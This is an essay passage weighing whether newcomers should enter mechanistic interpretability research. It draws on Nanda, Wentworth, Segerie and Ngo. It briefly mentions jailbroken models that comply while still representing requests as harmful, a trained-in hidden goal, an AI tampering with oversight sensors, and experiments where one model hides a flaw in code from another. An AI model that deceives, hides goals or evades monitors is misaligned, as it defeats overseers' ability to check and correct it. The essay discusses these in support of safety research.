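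Fast feedback cannot remove every error. Large networks often contain several mechanisms that could each produce the same behaviour, so a researcher can find a real one and mistake it for the whole explanation. Deleting a component may also change nothing because another component takes over its role. A learner who deleted the happiness direction and saw no effect therefore could not conclude from that alone that the network doesn't use it.

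Speed makes the problem of multiple testing worse. A learner who follows Nanda's advice to make a new plot every few minutes will look at dozens of patterns a day, and some will seem meaningful by chance. That does little harm while the learner is only collecting ideas, so the paper exempts exploratory work from its requirements. It becomes a problem when the learner presents one of those patterns as a finding, using the same data that suggested it.

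### Nanda's safeguards and the lone beginner

Nanda first replies that researchers should try hard to prove themselves wrong. He separates exploring to gather information from testing a hypothesis to find evidence for and against it. In the guide, he asks learners to spend five minutes before a test listing ways the hypothesis could be false. He also asks them to record which results they got before forming the hypothesis and which they got after.

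Nanda is most suspicious of exciting results, and a simple example shows why that is reasonable. Suppose one in ten exciting hypotheses is true, and a quick experiment supports 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. Although this experiment is much better than a coin toss, out of 100 hypotheses it will support 8 true ones and 18 false ones, so more than two-thirds of the hypotheses it supports will be false.

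He also tells people to start with simple methods and compare anything more elaborate against them, putting as much effort into tuning the simple method as their own. Wiblin's summary of their 2025 interview reports that basic probes had beaten fancier techniques in recent interpretability experiments.

More recently, Nanda has emphasized tasks with objective answers. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he recommends picking a goal that matters for safety, such as making a model believe it is not being tested, then finding a measurable task that can stand in for it today. Success on the task gives some evidence that the insight behind it is true. His team adopted this approach in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. But a task can reward the wrong thing. The happiness score, for example, would do this if incoherent but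 cheerful text raised it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a benchmark of usefulness can also mislead if nobody compares the score with the one expected by chance.

A beginner working alone can apply much of this, because random vectors, randomised networks and plain prompts require little extra code and no mentor's approval. The guide also suggests a starter project in which the learner uses any available method to uncover a secret word that a model has been trained to conceal. This is better practice in interpretation than the happiness vector because the learner can check whether a guess is right. However, finding the word does not prove that the learner understands how the model hides it.

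A lone beginner will struggle to think of the rival explanation that nobody has suggested yet. Chughtai and two colleagues had four lines of evidence and experiments designed to catch mistakes, and they still missed the explanation based on cosets. A good mentor helps because an experienced researcher can think of more alternatives to test. Nanda suggests asking a language model to attack the argument, but in 2025 he thought this "probably won't work".

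The beginner can, however, limit the claim to what the test shows. If *v* raises the happiness ratings more than each of 20 random vectors of the same length, and the text stays coherent, the beginner can report exactly that after a day's work. Showing that GPT-2 represents happiness along *v* would take a longer investigation, and probably other people to check it.

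## Whether easy entry is a good reason to choose the field

Easy entry is a modest point in favour of choosing mechanistic interpretability, since newcomers who need less preparation have more time left for research. But it can also be a reason to choose another field. A field that is easy to enter is open to thousands of other newcomers too, and it may be easy because it focuses on convenient problems rather than important ones.

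### The streetlight objection

Alignment researcher John Wentworth opens *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) with the old joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where he can see. Wentworth argues that most people in AI safety are doing the same. He is criticizing safety research as a whole, not interpretability in particular.

Wentworth explains how this happens with two invented graduates who each get a few months of funded research. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when nobody can check the report. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. He soon has small but tangible results, so he carries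 on and funders keep paying him, although nobody can easily measure whether his work helps humanity survive.

To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between a hard problem and an easy one. Each year, 80% of those on the easy problem stay with it, compared with 20% of those on the hard one. After two years, 32 people are left on the easy problem and 2 on the hard one, even though nobody judged the easy problem more important. A field like this can keep recruiting people and publishing papers without getting any closer to its original goal.

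Wentworth thinks individuals also avoid hard problems before they have really tried them. His third character, Carol, notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could do without trustworthy sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. She finds reasons for this afterwards, such as that the easier version is still useful progress.

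Wentworth's remedy is almost the opposite of Nanda's advice. He thinks it takes roughly the ability of a physics postdoc to start making progress on the core problems, and that nothing replaces years of technical study. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that interpretability is "a very shallow field", with few concepts to learn before a person can follow current papers. They could both be right about different problems, but Wentworth would then see the shallowness that encourages Nanda as a warning sign.

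Pressure towards easy problems does not show that they are the wrong problems to work on. Wentworth admits that he assumes they are, and refers readers elsewhere for the case. A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation, since working on an important problem is a poor use of a career if nobody can make progress on it. So the streetlight joke should only persuade people who already have some reason to think the easy problems are the wrong ones.

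Wentworth is also less critical of interpretability than of most safety research. In an exchange with Leo Gao, who has worked on interpretability at OpenAI, he said that 90% of the work was "crap", but that the field's incentives did not seem too bad. His complaint is mostly about speed, since he thought the field would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as humanity seems to have.

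### Newcomers and the pull of interpretability

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety courses in France, had already made a similar complaint about interpretability itself in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Most of the essay criticizes Nanda's list of ways the field might reduce risk, but in a section on recruitment, Segerie calls interpretability a "honeypot" for junior researchers and thinks most of them would do more good elsewhere, unless they are unusually suited to it.

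Segerie reports that 14 of the 16 projects at the end of the June 2023 course run by ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, were on interpretability. He also reports that Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. He says that he himself had a background in mathematics and machine learning, wondered how to reuse it, and took up interpretability without asking many questions.

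These figures show that the field was popular with beginners, but they don't show that too many of them ended up working in it. ARENA also teaches interpretability techniques, so its students may have been practising what they had just learned.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with Segerie's essay. He argued that nobody can foresee the uses of a scientific breakthrough, and that safety researchers work backwards from desired outcomes too much. He thought they should also look for questions that give useful feedback and a way into understanding the world. If he is right, fast feedback is a reason to choose a field, because it shows researchers which of their ideas are wrong. Ngo conceded that, judging by Segerie's figures, people were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

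When Segerie later reviewed his essay, he had become more hopeful about interpretability's progress. He still wanted a more varied field, and was pleased that ARENA, MATS and a third programme had broadened what they taught, so the 2023 figures may overstate the imbalance today. But he also admitted that he scheduled interpretability early in his own seminar because it gets students interested.

Fast feedback is probably part of the field's appeal, since some directions that might matter more for very capable AI lack that encouragement and are exhausting to work on. Career prospects may also attract people, since the work looks familiar to those who hire for ordinary machine learning jobs.

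### How Nanda's aims changed

In 2023 Nanda estimated that the whole field had 30 to 50 people. By July 2025, when he recorded his interview with 80,000 Hours, he expected it to be "disproportionately oversubscribed". One reason he gave was that the field is "an enormous nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle so absorbing that technical people take it up whatever its importance. He also thought people were drawn by teaching materials that were better than those of newer areas, and he pointed out that beginners need little computing power. He cites some of these same features when he tells people to start now.

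He thought some of this attraction was good, because some people, possibly including himself, would not otherwise have gone into safety work. But he said a bias towards one field also leads to a bad allocation of people.

His hopes for the research had also changed. When he entered the field, he thought it might be possible to understand everything important that happens inside a model. He expected the attempt to fail, but thought even a small chance of success made it worth trying. One of his own projects encouraged him. He found that a small network had learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, using an unexpected algorithm based on Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into waves.

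By September 2025 Nanda considered the goal of completely reverse engineering a model "basically doomed". He thought the evidence showed that models have some high-level structure that people can understand, plus a very long tail of ever more specialised rules of thumb. Researchers can often ignore the tail when they want a useful tool, but not when they want a guarantee that a model is honest, because deception could be in the part they haven't explained. He summed up the change for 80,000 Hours as going from a low chance of "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance of "a medium big deal".

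Linear probes are a good example of the second kind of success because they can be useful without a full explanation of the model. Nanda's team tested them on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. The tricked models often complied but still represented the request internally as harmful, and a probe could detect this. Nanda suggested using probes to decide which cases a more expensive monitor should examine. If a probe passes on only 1% of cases, the cost of monitoring falls about a hundredfold.

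Nanda's team at Google DeepMind adopted a pragmatic approach in December 2025, which fits this change of aims. The team also said it would pick problems that suited its members' skills. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists "pragmatic interpretability" as a separate research agenda.

The approach partly answers the streetlight objection, because the researcher starts from a problem that matters and only then looks for a way to test progress. But a researcher who needs a measurable task today will still pass over problems without one, and Wentworth thinks those include the hardest ones. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a separate concern that a method can improve a score without explaining anything about the model, and argues that researchers should be honest about whether they are after better scores or explanations.

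Nanda's warning to newcomers about fads suggests that the streetlight effect also operates within interpretability. He says a line of research becomes very popular for a year or so, makes some progress, runs into its limits, and then most researchers move on. His most recent example was incremental work on sparse autoencoders, the networks that split activations into parts, and he included papers he had been involved in. He criticized small refinements of the technique and projects that applied it to one more task just to see what happened. Ready-made autoencoders and good tutorials make such projects easy to start, which probably helps explain why there were so many.

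Nanda still recommended sparse autoencoders for exploring a model when researchers don't know what they are looking for. In one of his favourite results, Anthropic researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and had several teams race to find it, and a team with a sparse autoencoder won. He also told beginners not to worry about fads in their first throwaway projects.

### Crowding and personal fit

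Nanda told 80,000 Hours that someone who is "kind of indifferent" should probably go to a more neglected area. He named two newer ones, AI control and model organisms. AI control is the study of how to use an AI safely even if it is trying to get round its overseers. Researchers who work on model organisms deliberately produce models with bad traits to study them. Nanda was also concerned that few people seemed excited about scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check.

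Nanda thought many people in AI safety pay too much attention to neglectedness and treat researchers as interchangeable. He expected he would be much less effective in another field, partly because short feedback loops motivate him.

A simple model shows how these two considerations trade off. Suppose the total value of a field grows with the logarithm of the number of people in it, so that each new person adds less than the one before. If *V* is the importance of the field, *n* the number of people and *f* how productive a newcomer would be there compared with an average researcher, then the newcomer adds about

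*f* × *V* / *n*

On this assumption, if the field grew from 40 people to 300, the next average person would add about 87% less. And if interpretability had 300 researchers and an equally important field had 100, a newcomer would need to be three times as productive in interpretability to do as much good. These numbers are only illustrative, and the model leaves out the better tools and additional mentors that a bigger field can have.

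In his reply about fit, Nanda in effect argues that *f* can be very large for some people. He sees a big gap between his best trainees and the decent ones, and doubts that everyone in the top group would be as good at something else. Some are driven and flexible enough to succeed almost anywhere. Others are mainly excellent experimental scientists, which people in AI control also value, or need quick results to stay motivated. Wiblin doubted that 19- or 20-year-olds could already differ much in how well they suit neighbouring areas of AI safety, and Nanda admitted that he had no trial data on this. Nanda has also worked mostly with people who chose interpretability and passed his selection, so he has seen less of how others would do in the field, or how his trainees would have done elsewhere.

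He also pointed out that a field's growth is limited by mentors' and hiring managers' time as well as by interest. He would like good people to apply to several areas, since they are bad at predicting where they will fit. For example, he said, someone who is solid at interpretability but slightly below the bar for control might try only control because it is more neglected, and fail.

A wrong first choice may do little harm if skills transfer. Cody Rushing, one of Nanda's former MATS trainees, now works full time on control at the non-profit Redwood Research, a move Nanda thought was great. The team at Google DeepMind found that the skills and tastes of interpretability researchers carried over well to neglected problems outside the traditional field. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited to one trainee and a team describing its own change of direction, and people whose skills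 did not transfer would be harder to notice.

### Starting soon and starting here

Nanda's weekend project is a test of fit, but in the 80,000 Hours interview he warned against trying only one field. He said it is very easy to learn only about interpretability, conclude that it is amazing, and never think about anything else.

Interpretability has an advantage even when a newcomer tries several fields. A weekend of interpretability can end with a working steering vector and a plot, while a weekend on eliciting latent knowledge will probably end as Alice's months did, with a better idea of why the problem is hard. Someone who compares how much they enjoyed the two is partly comparing how quickly each produced a result, and neither weekend shows which field does more to reduce risk. It would help to ask instead whether they would still want to work on each problem after a month without progress.

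Newcomers can also follow the advice to start experiments soon in fields other than interpretability. In AI control, a newcomer can ask one language model to hide a flaw in some code and test whether another catches it. Someone interested in model organisms can fine-tune a small open model to behave badly in a chosen way and see how far the behaviour spreads. Both give quick results, although they have fewer polished tutorials than interpretability. The advice fits less well with the problems Wentworth cares about most, where there may be no informative experiment to run yet. The nearest equivalent there is to attempt the problem on paper before reading other people's attempts.

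A person needs further reasons to start in interpretability in particular, such as unusual fit or a belief that its problems matter more than the number of people working on them suggests. Nanda offers a reason that requires neither. He thinks people who are struggling to get into any area of AI safety may benefit from learning some interpretability, because they can pick up technical skills with few resources and without joining a team. This is a good reason to train in interpretability but a weaker reason to stay. People who train there will face the same pressure as Bob, who was getting steady results and so had no occasion to ask whether he should be working on something else.
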